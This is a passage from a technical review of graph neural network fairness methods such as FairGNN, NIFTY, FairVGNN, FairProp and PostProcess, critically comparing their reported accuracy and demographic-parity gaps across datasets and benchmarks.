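The full method repeats this step in every layer and adds a discriminator, a network trained to predict people's groups while the GNN is trained to prevent this. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent, then its ΔSP in points.

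| Version | Bail | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 87.6, 6.9 | 68.6, 3.8 | 66.8, 4.0 |
| Heavier edges between groups | 85.6, 6.6 | 68.2, 2.6 | 65.7, 3.5 |
| Changed features | 87.6, 5.5 | 68.0, 1.2 | 66.4, 2.5 |
| Discriminator only | 87.3, 5.9 | 68.4, 2.5 | 65.9, 2.0 |
| Full method | 87.7, 4.6 | 69.3, 0.6 | 67.8, 1.5 |

The full method lowered ΔSP on all three datasets without losing accuracy. On Pokec-z, the discriminator alone left a smaller gap (2.0 points) than the added features alone (2.7 points), although Yang and colleagues call the added features the most important part of the design.

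The claim that the added features provide extra information is also doubtful for the second version. The neural network's output depends only on a person's own features, so it can reflect a general pattern learned from the whole graph but nothing new about her actual neighbours.

The experiments also don't isolate how much deleting edges reduces accuracy. NIFTY is their example of an edge-dropping method, but it also alters features and trains the model to ignore a flipped sensitive attribute. It was five points less accurate than the plain GCN on Bail and 1.3 points less accurate on Pokec-n, while the two were almost equal on Pokec-z. The comparison didn't include FairDrop, which only deletes edges.

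### Suggesting new ties

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* that earlier methods are impractical because a platform can't expect users to drop their friends or accept a large number of suggestions. Their method, FairGuide, therefore only adds links, and limits how many.

FairGuide is designed for networks whose eventual use is unknown, so it aims to make communities less segregated. It sorts people into provisional communities by their features, spreads the community labels along the edges, and measures how differently the two groups are distributed over the communities. It then calculates how much each missing link would reduce this difference, favours links between groups, and adds 100 links, chosen partly at random. It repeats this process until it reaches the limit on added links.

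Lu and colleagues collected a new network of 32,132 GitHub users and 270,088 links showing who follows whom. The sensitive attribute is whether a user's country is developed or developing, and the model predicts which users have more than 35 followers. The added links equaled 4% of the existing links on GitHub, 3% on Pokec-n and 1.5% on Pokec-z.

| Dataset | ΔSP, original | ΔSP, random links | ΔSP, FairGuide | AUC, original | AUC, FairGuide |
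|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 12.5 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Pokec-n | 8.5 | 9.2 | 1.3 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| Pokec-z | 9.1 | 8.8 | 3.1 | 77.2 | 76.1 |

The improvement on Pokec-n is surprisingly large for so few added links. Even if every new link joined the two regions, $h$ would fall only from about 96% to 93%, so the links' placement must matter much more than their number.

The theory behind FairGuide doesn't explain this. Lu and colleagues prove that if communities are nearly unrelated to group and closely correlated with a model's predictions, the correlation between group and predictions is limited. But the limit is loose. Group and predictions could still have a correlation of 0.6 when group and community are uncorrelated and the correlation between community and predictions is 0.8. The communities also remained strongly related to group. When the researchers ran a standard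 community detection algorithm on the repaired Pokec-n, the difference between regions was 74 points, down from 83.

The GitHub data is real, but it makes an awkward test because the label is a follower count and the edges are follows. A model may be partly counting edges to predict the label, and adding edges changes that count without changing the label. The experiments also assume that users accept every suggested link. FairGuide limits the total number of links but not the number per user, so some users could get far more suggestions than they would tolerate.

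### Does an edited graph still describe people?

Ties can carry legitimate information. If Ana and Bea each run a shop with a partner who always repays, a lender has the same reason to consider both partners. But if Ana's partner belongs to her group and Bea's partner doesn't belong to hers, FairDrop at its usual setting keeps Ana's tie in a quarter of the training copies and Bea's in three quarters. Two equally informative ties then count differently because of the partners' groups, and the graph is no longer an accurate record of who works with whom.

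The usual reply is that the edited graph is used only for training. Spinelli and colleagues describe FairDrop as data augmentation, which varies the data a model learns from, and dropping an edge from the training copy doesn't change anyone's real friendships. Khajehnejad and colleagues changed the weights only to choose who should start spreading a message, then simulated its spread on the original network. In *FAROS*, Badaoui, Kharouiche and colleagues (2025) go further and train on an artificial graph. They switch some nodes' sensitive attributes while a model generates the graph, so they don't edit anyone's real ties.

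This reply works less well when a lender uses a GNN, because a GNN needs a graph to score applicants as well as to learn. If the lender scores Ana on the edited graph, her result depends on an altered list of her connections. If it uses the original graph, the original mix of neighbours returns. With $h = 0.95$, a model trained with FairDrop would have learned from neighbourhoods that were 86% same-group, but it would score applicants using neighbourhoods that are 95% same-group. The reply doesn't apply to FairGuide at all, because FairGuide is meant to change whom people actually know. Its new links would become real ties if users accepted them, and the question would be whether people benefit from them.

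On Pokec, editing the graph could reduce accuracy by at most roughly the amount the friendships add, which was about three to four points in Qian and colleagues' comparison of a GCN with an MLP. EDITS and FairGuide each lowered AUC there by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. A lender whose borrowers share businesses or debts could lose more accuracy.

The objection largely disappears when researchers drew the edges themselves, as they did for German Credit. Deleting one of those edges misrepresents no relationship and loses almost no information that isn't already in the table. But there is also little reason to repair the graph, since an MLP that ignored the edges was as accurate as a GCN in Qian and colleagues' tests and had a far smaller ΔSP. EDITS achieved its largest reduction, from 43 points to 2, on this dataset, where a lender could avoid most of the problem by not adding edges.

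## Which methods change training, message passing or the final decisions?

Researchers can also leave the graph unchanged and correct the bias later. Some add a penalty during training, some change how each layer uses information from neighbours, and some override a few of the final decisions.

### Hiding group membership from an adversary

Dai and Wang designed their method, FairGNN, for platforms that know few people's groups, as in their Pokec tests with only 200 known regions. The classifier in FairGNN is an ordinary GNN that computes a representation $h$ for each user and a prediction $\hat{y}$ from it. A second GNN, the estimator, guesses the regions that the platform doesn't know. Write $\hat{s}$ for a user's known or guessed region. An adversary then tries to predict $\hat{s}$ from $h$, while the classifier trains to make it fail. The combined objective is

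$$\min_{G,E}\;\max_{A}\;\; L_C + L_E + \alpha L_R + \beta L_A,$$

where $G$, $E$ and $A$ are the parameters of the classifier, estimator and adversary. $L_C$ and $L_E$ measure the classifier's and estimator's errors on users whose label or region is known, and $L_A$ is higher the better the adversary does. (The paper's combined formula subtracts $L_A$, which would reward the classifier for revealing regions. An earlier equation in the paper agrees with the sign used here.)

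The remaining term, $L_R$, is the absolute covariance between $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{y}$. If a share $p$ of users have $\hat{s}=1$ and the rest have $\hat{s}=0$, it equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. It therefore penalises something close to ΔSP. On Pokec-z, the adversary and this penalty each reduced ΔSP when used alone, but using both reduced it much further.

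| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairGNN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN | ΔEO, GCN | ΔEO, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.2 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | 70.5 | 70.1 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| NBA | 71.2 | 71.1 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

The drop of nine points on Pokec-z is too large to be chance. The NBA result is suspiciously good, because with only about 200 players in the test set, a model whose predictions were unrelated to nationality would still have a ΔSP of about six points on average. Perhaps all five runs used the same lucky split, or the choice of settings favoured small gaps on the test players.

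### Estimates that share their mistakes

The adversary trains mostly on guessed regions, but Dai and Wang prove that this can still equalise predictions between the true regions. Let $a$ be the share of users who really live in region 1 among those whom the estimator puts there, and $b$ the share among those whom it puts in region 0. If the classifier defeats the adversary completely, $h$ has the same distribution in both guessed groups. Assume also that once we know a user's true region, the guess carries no further information about $h$. Then

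$$(a-b)\,\big(p(h \mid s=1) - p(h \mid s=0)\big) = 0.$$

An estimator that does better than chance has $a \neq b$, so $h$ must have the same distribution in both true regions.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption is doubtful. Dai and Wang defend it by pointing out that the estimator and classifier share no parameters, but the two do share inputs, so they can make the same errors. For example, the estimator is likely to assign the wrong region to a user whose friends mostly live in the other region, and the classifier computes her representation from those same friends.

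The table shows how the theorem can fail when the estimator is right about 80% of users. For simplicity, $h$ is just the prediction.

| True region | Guessed region | Users | Positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 30 |

Half the users in each guessed group get a positive prediction, so the adversary gets no information about the group and the covariance is zero. But 70% of users actually in region 1 get a positive prediction, compared with 30% in region 0, so ΔSP is 40 points. This case is extreme, but the design does not rule out milder ones.

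FairGNN's published training procedure also trains the estimator on the combined objective, so the estimator can lower the penalty by changing its predictions for users whose region is unknown. Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, left FairGNN out of their comparison partly because it relies on one ordinary GNN to correct another, which they call a "limited circular dependency".

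The experimental results don't depend on the theorem, because Dai and Wang measured the gaps with users' true regions. ΔSP was only slightly higher when they used the less accurate MLP as the estimator, so errors in the guessed regions seem to have done little harm on Pokec-z. Training on the 200 known regions alone, without an estimator, left a much larger gap.

### Matching people with altered copies

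Agarwal and colleagues take a different approach in NIFTY, the method for which they built the three similarity graphs. NIFTY makes altered copies of each person and trains a GNN to represent the person and the copies alike. The alterations are flipping the sensitive attribute, adding noise to other features and dropping a few edges. The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_c + \lambda\,L_s, \qquad L_s = \tfrac12\big[D(t(z),\tilde z) + D(t(\tilde z), z)\big],$$

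averaged over people. $L_c$ is the usual classification error, $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the representations of a person and a copy, and $t$ is a small extra layer. $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Training treats the second item in each $D$ as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6.

NIFTY also rescales the weights that each layer applies to a person's own values, so that these weights can't magnify a change in those values. The table shows results for a GCN, with AUC in percent.

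| Dataset | Labels changed by flip, GCN | With NIFTY | ΔSP, GCN | With NIFTY | AUC, GCN | With NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 21.4% | 1.1% | 41.9 | 15.1 | 74.0 | 70.3 |
| Bail | 9.0% | 0.8% | 8.5 | 3.2 | 86.5 | 81.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 2.0% | 0.6% | 10.8 | 12.4 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

With NIFTY, flipping the sensitive attribute changed far fewer predictions on all three datasets, but ΔSP, the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, rose slightly on Credit Defaulter. Other features and neighbours can still reveal a person's group, so the first result doesn't justify Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that the person's representation no longer depends on group membership.

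NIFTY's AUC dropped by five points on Bail, so the claim that it doesn't sacrifice predictive performance is also too strong. Most of that drop seems to come from rescaling the weights. AUC was 84.8% and ΔSP 4.3 points with the new loss function alone, compared with 80.0% and 5.9 points with the rescaling alone.

The theory behind the rescaling also has a gap. Agarwal and colleagues state that flipping a person's attribute can change her representation by at most the product of the norms of the rescaled weight matrices, which is one. Their proof omits the term for neighbours on the grounds that NIFTY rarely drops edges. But even when every edge stays, the neighbours' representations include the flipped attribute from the second layer on, so the term still matters.

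Suppose Ana has ten friends who are connected only to her, all the weights are 1, and her attribute changes from 0 to 1. After one layer, her value and each friend's value rise by 1. In the second layer, her new value is the sum of her own and her friends' values, so it rises by 11, although the theorem allows at most 1. NIFTY doesn't rescale the weights on neighbours, so nothing prevents this.

Flipping the attribute changes the input by one, so even a valid limit of one would only show that the layers don't magnify the change. The low flip rates are better evidence for NIFTY than the theorem is.

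### Hiding columns that become revealing

FairVGNN, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, hides features that reveal group membership. It builds on the finding that some columns of German Credit become correlated with gender only after message passing. To test whether this matters, the researchers hid the four columns most correlated with gender, either before or after message passing. The table gives ΔSP for an MLP, a GCN and GIN (a GNN that sums over neighbours).

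| Model | Nothing hidden | Ranked before message passing | Ranked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 29.3 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| GCN | 35.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| GIN | 13.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The researchers attribute the improvement in the last column to leakage through message passing. But the MLP, which doesn't use message passing, improved too. The second ranking may simply have produced a better set of columns to hide.

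These figures also weaken the case that edges cause most of the gap on German Credit. Here the GCN's ΔSP is only six points higher than the MLP's, whereas Qian and colleagues found a 29-point difference. The size of the effect depends on how researchers set up the MLP.

FairVGNN learns which columns to hide instead of ranking them. It gives each column $j$ a probability $p_j$ of staying visible, draws several random masks and trains a GNN on the masked data. A discriminator tries to identify people's groups from the resulting representations. The part that generates masks has the loss

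$$\big(d(h) - 0.5\big)^2 + \alpha\,\|m - \mathbf{1}\|^2,$$

where $d(h)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that someone belongs to group 1, and the mask $m$ has a 1 for each visible column and a 0 for each hidden one. The loss is lowest when the discriminator can only guess and no column is hidden. Because the discriminator works on representations that have already been through message passing, it can also detect columns that become revealing only then.

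FairVGNN then limits the first layer's weights on column $j$ to $\epsilon p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the column stays visible. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a column stays visible 20% of the time, no weight on it can exceed 0.02. This provably lowers an upper bound on the distance between the groups' average representations. But a smaller distance doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in predictions, because if the weight limit halved every number in the representation, the final classifier could double its weights and make the same predictions as before.

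The next table compares a plain GCN with FairVGNN. It also shows the accuracy of giving everyone the most common label, assuming the test sets have the same mix of labels as the full data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairVGNN | Same label for everyone | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 73.4 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
| Credit Defaulter | 73.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 12.9 | 5.0 |
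| Bail | 84.6 | 84.7 | 62.4 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

On German Credit, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that FairVGNN approved about 97% of applicants, compared with about 81% for the GCN. Its AUC was 72.4%, so it could still rank applicants, but a stricter cutoff might bring back the gap in approval rates between groups. On Bail, where FairVGNN clearly distinguished between people, ΔSP fell by less than a point. The most convincing result is for GraphSAGE on Credit Defaulter, where ΔSP fell from 15.7 to 4.9 points and accuracy rose to 79.9%, two points above that of a constant classifier.

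### Correcting each round of message passing

Averaging over neighbours can be seen as one step towards solving an optimisation problem. In *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, Jiang and colleagues add fairness to that problem and derive a new kind of layer, called fair message passing or FMP. The problem is

$$\min_F\; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\text{tr}(F^\top \tilde L F) + \frac12\|F - X\|^2 + \lambda_f\,\|\Delta_s\, SF(F)\|_1.$$

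$F$ contains each person's score for each label. The first term penalises differences between neighbours' scores, and the second keeps the scores close to $X$, which an MLP computes from people's own features. In the third term, $SF$ turns scores into probabilities, and $\Delta_s$ takes the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose groups A and B have two members each, with no edges between the groups. The MLP gives both people in A an 80% chance of approval and both in B a 40% chance, and $F$ starts out equal to $X$. Let $\lambda_s$ be 1 and $\lambda_f$ be 0.3. FMP also keeps a running correction $u$, which starts at zero. One update has five steps:

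1. Average over neighbours and mix the result with $X$ in equal parts. Nothing changes here, because members of a group have the same scores.
2. Adjust the scores by the old correction, which is still zero.
3. Measure the gap between the groups, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and add it to $u$.
4. Reduce $u$ to the maximum, $\lambda_f = 0.3$.
5. Return to the scores from step 1 and adjust them by the new $u$. This lowers the chance of approval in A to 79.2% and raises it in B to 41.7%.

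The gap shrinks from 40 to about 37.5 points, and further updates would shrink it more.

On a large graph, this correction nearly disappears. The formula divides each person's adjustment by the size of their group, which is two in the example but at least 23,000 on Pokec-z. With the published step sizes and a gap of ten points, the first update would change a person's log-odds of a positive prediction by about 0.000002. A larger $\lambda_f$ wouldn't help, because it only raises the maximum for $u$, and a few more updates would add little.

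Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a ΔSP of 0.8 points on Pokec-z, against 1.6 for an MLP and 3.3 for a GCN. The printed equations can't explain this improvement. Their code may scale the correction differently, or the differences may be due to chance, since they are about the size of the sampling error.

Later tests by Kariotakis and Konar suggest that the correction often does very little. On Bail, FMP had a ΔSP of 19.1 points, compared with 18.4 for APPNP, which does the same averaging without the fairness term. When they adapted both methods to predict a number instead of a label, FMP also had slightly larger gaps than APPNP on both Pokec graphs.

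Zhu and colleagues object that FMP lacks a direct explanation of how it improves fairness metrics. Their alternative, GMMD, adjusts each person's representation by adding the representations of people in the other group and subtracting those of people in the same group, with more weight on similar representations. This brings the two groups' representations closer together whether or not any edges connect the groups.

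### Making group averages equal

FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar published in October 2026, makes the correction exact. It starts from APPNP, which computes initial representations with an MLP and then repeatedly averages over neighbours. After each round, FairProp shifts everyone in group $k$ by the same amount:

$$h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar h - \bar h_k.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average over everyone and $\bar h_k$ is the average in person $v$'s group. If two groups of equal size have averages of 2 and 0, everyone in the first loses 1 and everyone in the second gains 1. The size of a group doesn't weaken the correction, and this step has no setting to tune. Because it acts on representations instead of label probabilities, it also works for link prediction and for regression, where a model predicts a number.

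A single shift at the end would also make the group averages equal. Correcting every round makes neighbours' representations as similar as possible while keeping them close to the MLP's output and the group averages equal.

Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. Suppose the final scores are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 in one group and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 in the other, and the lender approves anyone with a positive score. Both averages are zero, but the lender approves two of the three people in the first group and only one of the three in the second.

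Kariotakis and Konar account for this in an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\Big(\|W\|\,\delta + 2\max_k\sqrt{\text{tr}(W C_k W^\top)}\Big).$$

$W$ holds the final layer's weights, $\delta$ is the distance between the group averages, $C_k$ describes the spread within group $k$, and $L$ is ½. FairProp makes $\delta$ zero but does not remove the second term. If the square root is 1, the difference could still be as large as 71 points. In regression with a linear final layer, the second term disappears, so equal average representations guarantee equal average predictions.

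The classification results are averages over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP | ΔSP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The gaps shrank with almost no loss of accuracy, however loose the limit was. The Bail result is less impressive than it looks because APPNP's accuracy there was only about five points above that of a constant classifier, while Qian and colleagues' MLP reached 88% with a ΔSP below one point.

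For link prediction, Kariotakis and Konar used three citation networks, so these results concern documents, not people. The difference in average score between same-group and cross-group pairs was initially between 0.014 and 0.081. It fell to at most 0.003, and AUC fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points. They also tried penalising the spread within groups. This could remove the remaining difference, but only by making all the representations nearly identical, which ruined the predictions.

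In regression, the reported gaps are exactly zero on German Credit and both Pokec graphs. The average error hardly changed on Pokec but rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on German Credit. The exact zeros are puzzling because making averages equal over a whole graph wouldn't make them exactly equal in a random test set, so the reported gaps may include people from the training data.

FMP and FairProp both need everyone's group when making predictions, as well as during training. Two applicants with identical representations before the shift get different ones after it if they belong to different groups. Changing Ana's group therefore changes her shift, so FairProp could do badly on the test that NIFTY is designed to pass. A lender that isn't allowed to use group membership in decisions couldn't use either method.

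### Overruling some of the decisions

Merchant and Castillo propose one method for use before training and another for use afterwards. The first, PFR-AX, changes both features and edges. It pairs people from different groups who rank similarly on a chosen variable, such as the size of the loan they requested. It then recomputes the features so that these pairs, and people with similar records, are close together. It does the same to a DeepWalk embedding and builds a new graph from the result. The chosen variable determines who counts as comparable, and for Pokec-z it was spoken language, which may itself differ between regions.

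The second method, PostProcess, needs only the model's predictions and people's groups. It takes everyone in the protected group whom the model rejected, picks a random share $\gamma$ of them and approves them. If the model approved a share $a$ of the protected group and a larger share $b$ of the other group, the protected group's rate becomes $a + \gamma(1-a)$. The gap closes when

$$\gamma = \frac{b-a}{1-a}.$$

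If the approval rate is 60% for the protected group and 80% for the other group, approving half of the protected group's rejected applicants makes the rates equal, and approving more than half reverses the gap. Nobody loses an approval, but some of the new approvals will be mistakes. Suppose the protected group has 100 applicants and 10 of the 40 rejected ones would repay. Approving 20 of the 40 at random adds 5 good loans and 15 bad ones on average. Approving the 20 with the highest scores would usually add fewer bad loans and would avoid choosing at random between people with the same record.

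Merchant and Castillo compared these methods with NIFTY, EDITS and deleting the sensitive attribute. The table shows their results for a GCN. For PostProcess, it uses the value of $\gamma$ that gave the lowest ΔSP.

| Method | German Credit, AUC | German Credit, ΔSP | Credit Defaulter, AUC | Credit Defaulter, ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.7 | 5.2 | 72.0 | 2.5 |
| Deleting the attribute | 68.8 | 2.9 | 68.1 | 6.2 |
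| EDITS | 69.5 | 3.6 | 70.4 | 2.1 |
| PFR-AX | 63.8 | 3.9 | 72.7 | 1.3 |
| NIFTY | 65.8 | 2.2 | 71.5 | 3.6 |
| PostProcess | 67.0 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 1.4 |

Across three GNN designs on these two datasets, PostProcess had a lower ΔSP than NIFTY in five of six comparisons, and its AUC was never more than 0.2 points lower. It also takes almost no computing time, whereas NIFTY needed about 22 minutes on Pokec-z.

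PostProcess can widen the gap between groups if nobody checks which group has the lower approval rate. On Penn94, a Facebook network with gender as the sensitive attribute, it raised a GCN's ΔSP from 1.9 to 2.8 points, as would happen if the protected group already had the higher rate. PostProcess also doesn't control ΔEO, which rose from 1.3 to 3.7 points for the GCN on German Credit.

The uncorrected GCN's ΔSP of 5.2 points on German Credit is far below the 35 points in the FairVGNN paper and the 42 in the NIFTY paper. Merchant and Castillo attribute such differences partly to their data splits and partly to reporting the model at the end of training instead of the best version found during training. Results for corrected models vary as much between papers. On German Credit, FairGNN had a ΔSP of 38 points in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, which used its recommended settings, but only 3.5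 in the FairVGNN paper, which tuned them.

PostProcess matters as a baseline because anyone who has the decisions and group memberships can use it to bring ΔSP close to zero for a given set of applicants. A more complicated method should therefore be more accurate at the same ΔSP, or work where PostProcess can't.

FairGNN may pass this test on Pokec-z. If 70% of a GCN's rejections are correct, closing the 9.9-point gap with random approvals would lower accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points, depending on which region has the lower approval rate. FairGNN lost only 0.2 points. Approving borderline users instead of random ones might reduce accuracy just as little, and Dai and Wang didn't compare FairGNN with any method that changes finished decisions. But FairGNN worked when only 200 users' regions were known, while PostProcess needs the group of everyone whose decision it might change.

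## Do the reported gains hold up in a common test?

Papers that propose a fairness method usually test competing methods too, and results for the same method can differ by tens of points between papers. One easily overlooked cause is that a model makes many passes, or epochs, through its training data, and researchers have to choose which epoch's version to report.

### Choosing which version to report

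Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on German Credit and judged its versions by three rules that other researchers had used. Each rule uses results on a validation set, which contains people who appear in neither the training data nor the test. The last column comes from a second test in the paper's appendix, which also covers a replacement rule.

| Version kept | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | ΔSP, second test |
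|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps above a minimum accuracy and AUC | 69.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Lowest loss | 69.2 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Highest AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Replacement rule | – | – | – | 1.5 |

FairGNN's code keeps the version with the smallest gaps, and NIFTY's code keeps the one with the lowest loss. But when Agarwal and colleagues compared the two methods, they chose FairGNN's version by its AUC. In the first test above, choosing by AUC lowers accuracy by nearly eight points, so some of the difference they found between the methods may come from the rules for choosing a version.

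Choosing by loss gave the largest ΔSP on German Credit in the first test and the smallest in the second, so no rule is reliably the fairest on that dataset. The rules matter less on Pokec, where FairGNN's ΔSP varied by less than a point. On NBA, choosing by AUC selected a version of FairGNN that predicted a below-median salary for every player, so its gaps were zero but its accuracy was only 47.9%. Its AUC was still 79.8% because AUC measures how well a model ranks players, regardless of the cutoff.

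The replacement rule, which Qian and colleagues used to compare MLPs with GCNs, picks the fairest version whose accuracy, AUC and F1 are all close to their best values. The published procedure tries six thresholds, from 95% of the best value down to 90%, and keeps the fairest version found under any of them. Only the 90% threshold affects the result, because every version that passes a stricter threshold also passes this one.

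Using one rule for all methods makes the comparison more even, but this rule favours models that approve almost everyone, as the MLP seems to have done in most runs on Credit Defaulter. In the second test, the version selected by the rule had an accuracy of 72.0%, close to the roughly 70.0% that comes from approving everyone on German Credit. The NBA result shows that the AUC threshold doesn't prevent the rule from selecting such models.

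### The same methods in other hands

Two larger benchmarks have also tested several methods under common conditions. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* covers ten methods, seven for group fairness and three for individual fairness, on seven graphs with three runs each. It uses the settings with the lowest validation loss, so the tuning did not take fairness into account. Two of the graphs are new co-authorship networks, AMiner-S with 39,424 researchers and AMiner-L with 129,726. The model predicts a researcher's field, and the sensitive attribute is the continent where the researcher works.

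Sasaki tested a plain GNN and seven fairness methods on nine graphs. He combined each method with four types of GNN and three rules for stopping training, for a total of 96 combinations. The rules maximise accuracy, F1, or the sum of accuracy and F1 minus half the sum of the two gaps. He used five splits of the data, with 60% of people for training and 20% for testing.

The next table gives the ΔSP of a plain GCN, then the ΔSP with the fairness method. Sasaki's figures are for the accuracy rule and the small versions of Pokec.

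| Method and dataset | Original paper | Qian and colleagues | *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN, Pokec-z | 9.9 → 0.9 | 4.8 → 2.4 | 10.4 → 2.1 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| FairGNN, Pokec-n | 9.6 → 0.8 | 7.8 → 5.8 | 14.7 → 8.1 | 7.9 → 4.5 |
| NIFTY, German Credit | 41.9 → 15.1 | 36.7 → 4.8 | 32.4 → 0.3 | – |
| NIFTY, Bail | 8.5 → 3.2 | 7.4 → 5.0 | 8.5 → 7.9 | 8.3 → 8.8 |
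| NIFTY, Credit Defaulter | 10.8 → 12.4 | 11.5 → 8.6 | 20.6 → 12.5 | 3.8 → 4.7 |

FairGNN narrowed the gap in every test shown here, but none of the later gaps in the table is below one point. Qian and colleagues found a gap of 0.8 points on Pokec-z in a separate test of selection rules. FairGNN slightly widened the gap on Sasaki's large versions of Pokec. How much accuracy it loses is also uncertain. Dai and Wang reported a loss of less than half a point on each Pokec graph, while Qian and colleagues found losses of 3.4 and 4.4 points, which left FairGNN about as accurate as an MLP.

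The best evidence for FairGNN comes from Qian and colleagues' artificial networks, where the researchers built bias into the edges. FairGNN cut ΔSP from 11.0 to 1.8 points on Syn-1 and from 22.0 to 1.2 on Syn-2, and remained more accurate than an MLP on both. NIFTY, which isn't designed to equalise rates of positive predictions, raised ΔSP to 15.8 points on Syn-1 and 31.9 on Syn-2.

### When a fairness method widens the gap

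With a GCN and the accuracy rule, the fairness methods in Sasaki's benchmark had a larger ΔSP than the plain GCN in 30 of 51 comparisons. ΔSP was larger with NIFTY on eight of nine graphs, with FairSIN on six and with FairDrop on three. Many of these increases are tiny, but others contradict published gains. On Bail, for example, Yang and colleagues reported that FairSIN cut ΔSP from 6.9 to 4.6 points, but Sasaki found a rise from 8.3 to 9.4. FairSIN's own code selects the version to keep based on a balance of accuracy and fairness, so the accuracy rule may put it at a disadvantage.

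Averaged over all the settings, NIFTY and FairSIN ranked well on accuracy, while FairGNN, FairDrop and undersampling ranked well on fairness. Undersampling usually means discarding training examples until the groups are balanced, and it needs no special model. With a GCN and the accuracy rule, it had the smallest ΔSP of any method on both small Pokec graphs, at 1.8 points on Pokec-z and 3.7 on Pokec-n. Its accuracy was more than three points below the plain GCN's on Pokec-z but equal to it on Pokec-n. There is little reason to use a more complicated method on Pokec unless it beats undersampling. On Bail, undersampling did worse than the plain GCN on both accuracy and ΔSP, so it isn't a general solution.

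Sasaki also estimated how much of the variation in each measure came from the method, the type of GNN and the stopping rule. He used Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds to the explained variation across all possible orders of adding the factors.

| Graphs | Measure | Method | Type of GNN | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and Credit Defaulter | ΔSP | 55% | 7% | 38% |
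| Bail and Credit Defaulter | ΔEO | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Pokec | ΔSP | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Pokec | ΔEO | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 49% | 4% | 47% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔEO | 48% | 2% | 50% |

On the two similarity graphs, the stopping rule accounts for four times as much of the variation in ΔEO as the fairness method. A paper that uses one rule for its own method and another for its competitors could therefore report a difference that has little to do with the methods. This comparison uses shares of the variation, so it doesn't show how large the differences in ΔEO were.

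In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, FairWalk and CrossWalk did best on ΔSP and ΔEO. The researchers partly attribute this to both methods ignoring people's features, which can carry bias. But on German Credit and Credit Defaulter, the two methods had AUCs of only 51% to 56%, close to guessing, and a model that can barely tell people apart has little chance to treat groups differently. FairVGNN had the best AUC on both Pokec graphs and Credit Defaulter, and its ΔSP on these three was 39% to 64% lower than the plain GCN's. EDITS and FairEdit ran out of memory on everything except the three similarity graphs, so their rankings don't show how they perform on graphs of real ties.

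The three methods for individual fairness had a larger ΔSP than the plain GCN in seven of 18 comparisons. REDRESS, for example, raised it from 14.3 to 23.8 points on Pokec-n.

### Comparing with a rule that approves everyone

About 70% of the clients in German Credit are good risks, so approving everyone gives an accuracy of 70.0% and an F1 of 82.4%, with both gaps at zero. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on this dataset, including its own, FairMIB. All eight had accuracies between 69.7% and 70.2%. The approval rates below follow from the reported accuracy and F1, assuming that 70% of the test clients are good risks.

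| Method | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | Implied approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 71.0 | 80.8 | 33.8 | 81% |
| NIFTY | 69.9 | 81.4 | 5.7 | 92% |
| FairVGNN | 70.2 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 97% |
| FairMIB | 70.2 | 82.5 | 0.4 | over 99% |
| Approve everyone | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 | 100% |

FairGNN's results in Qian and colleagues' test, 69.8% and 82.1%, imply an approval rate of about 99%.

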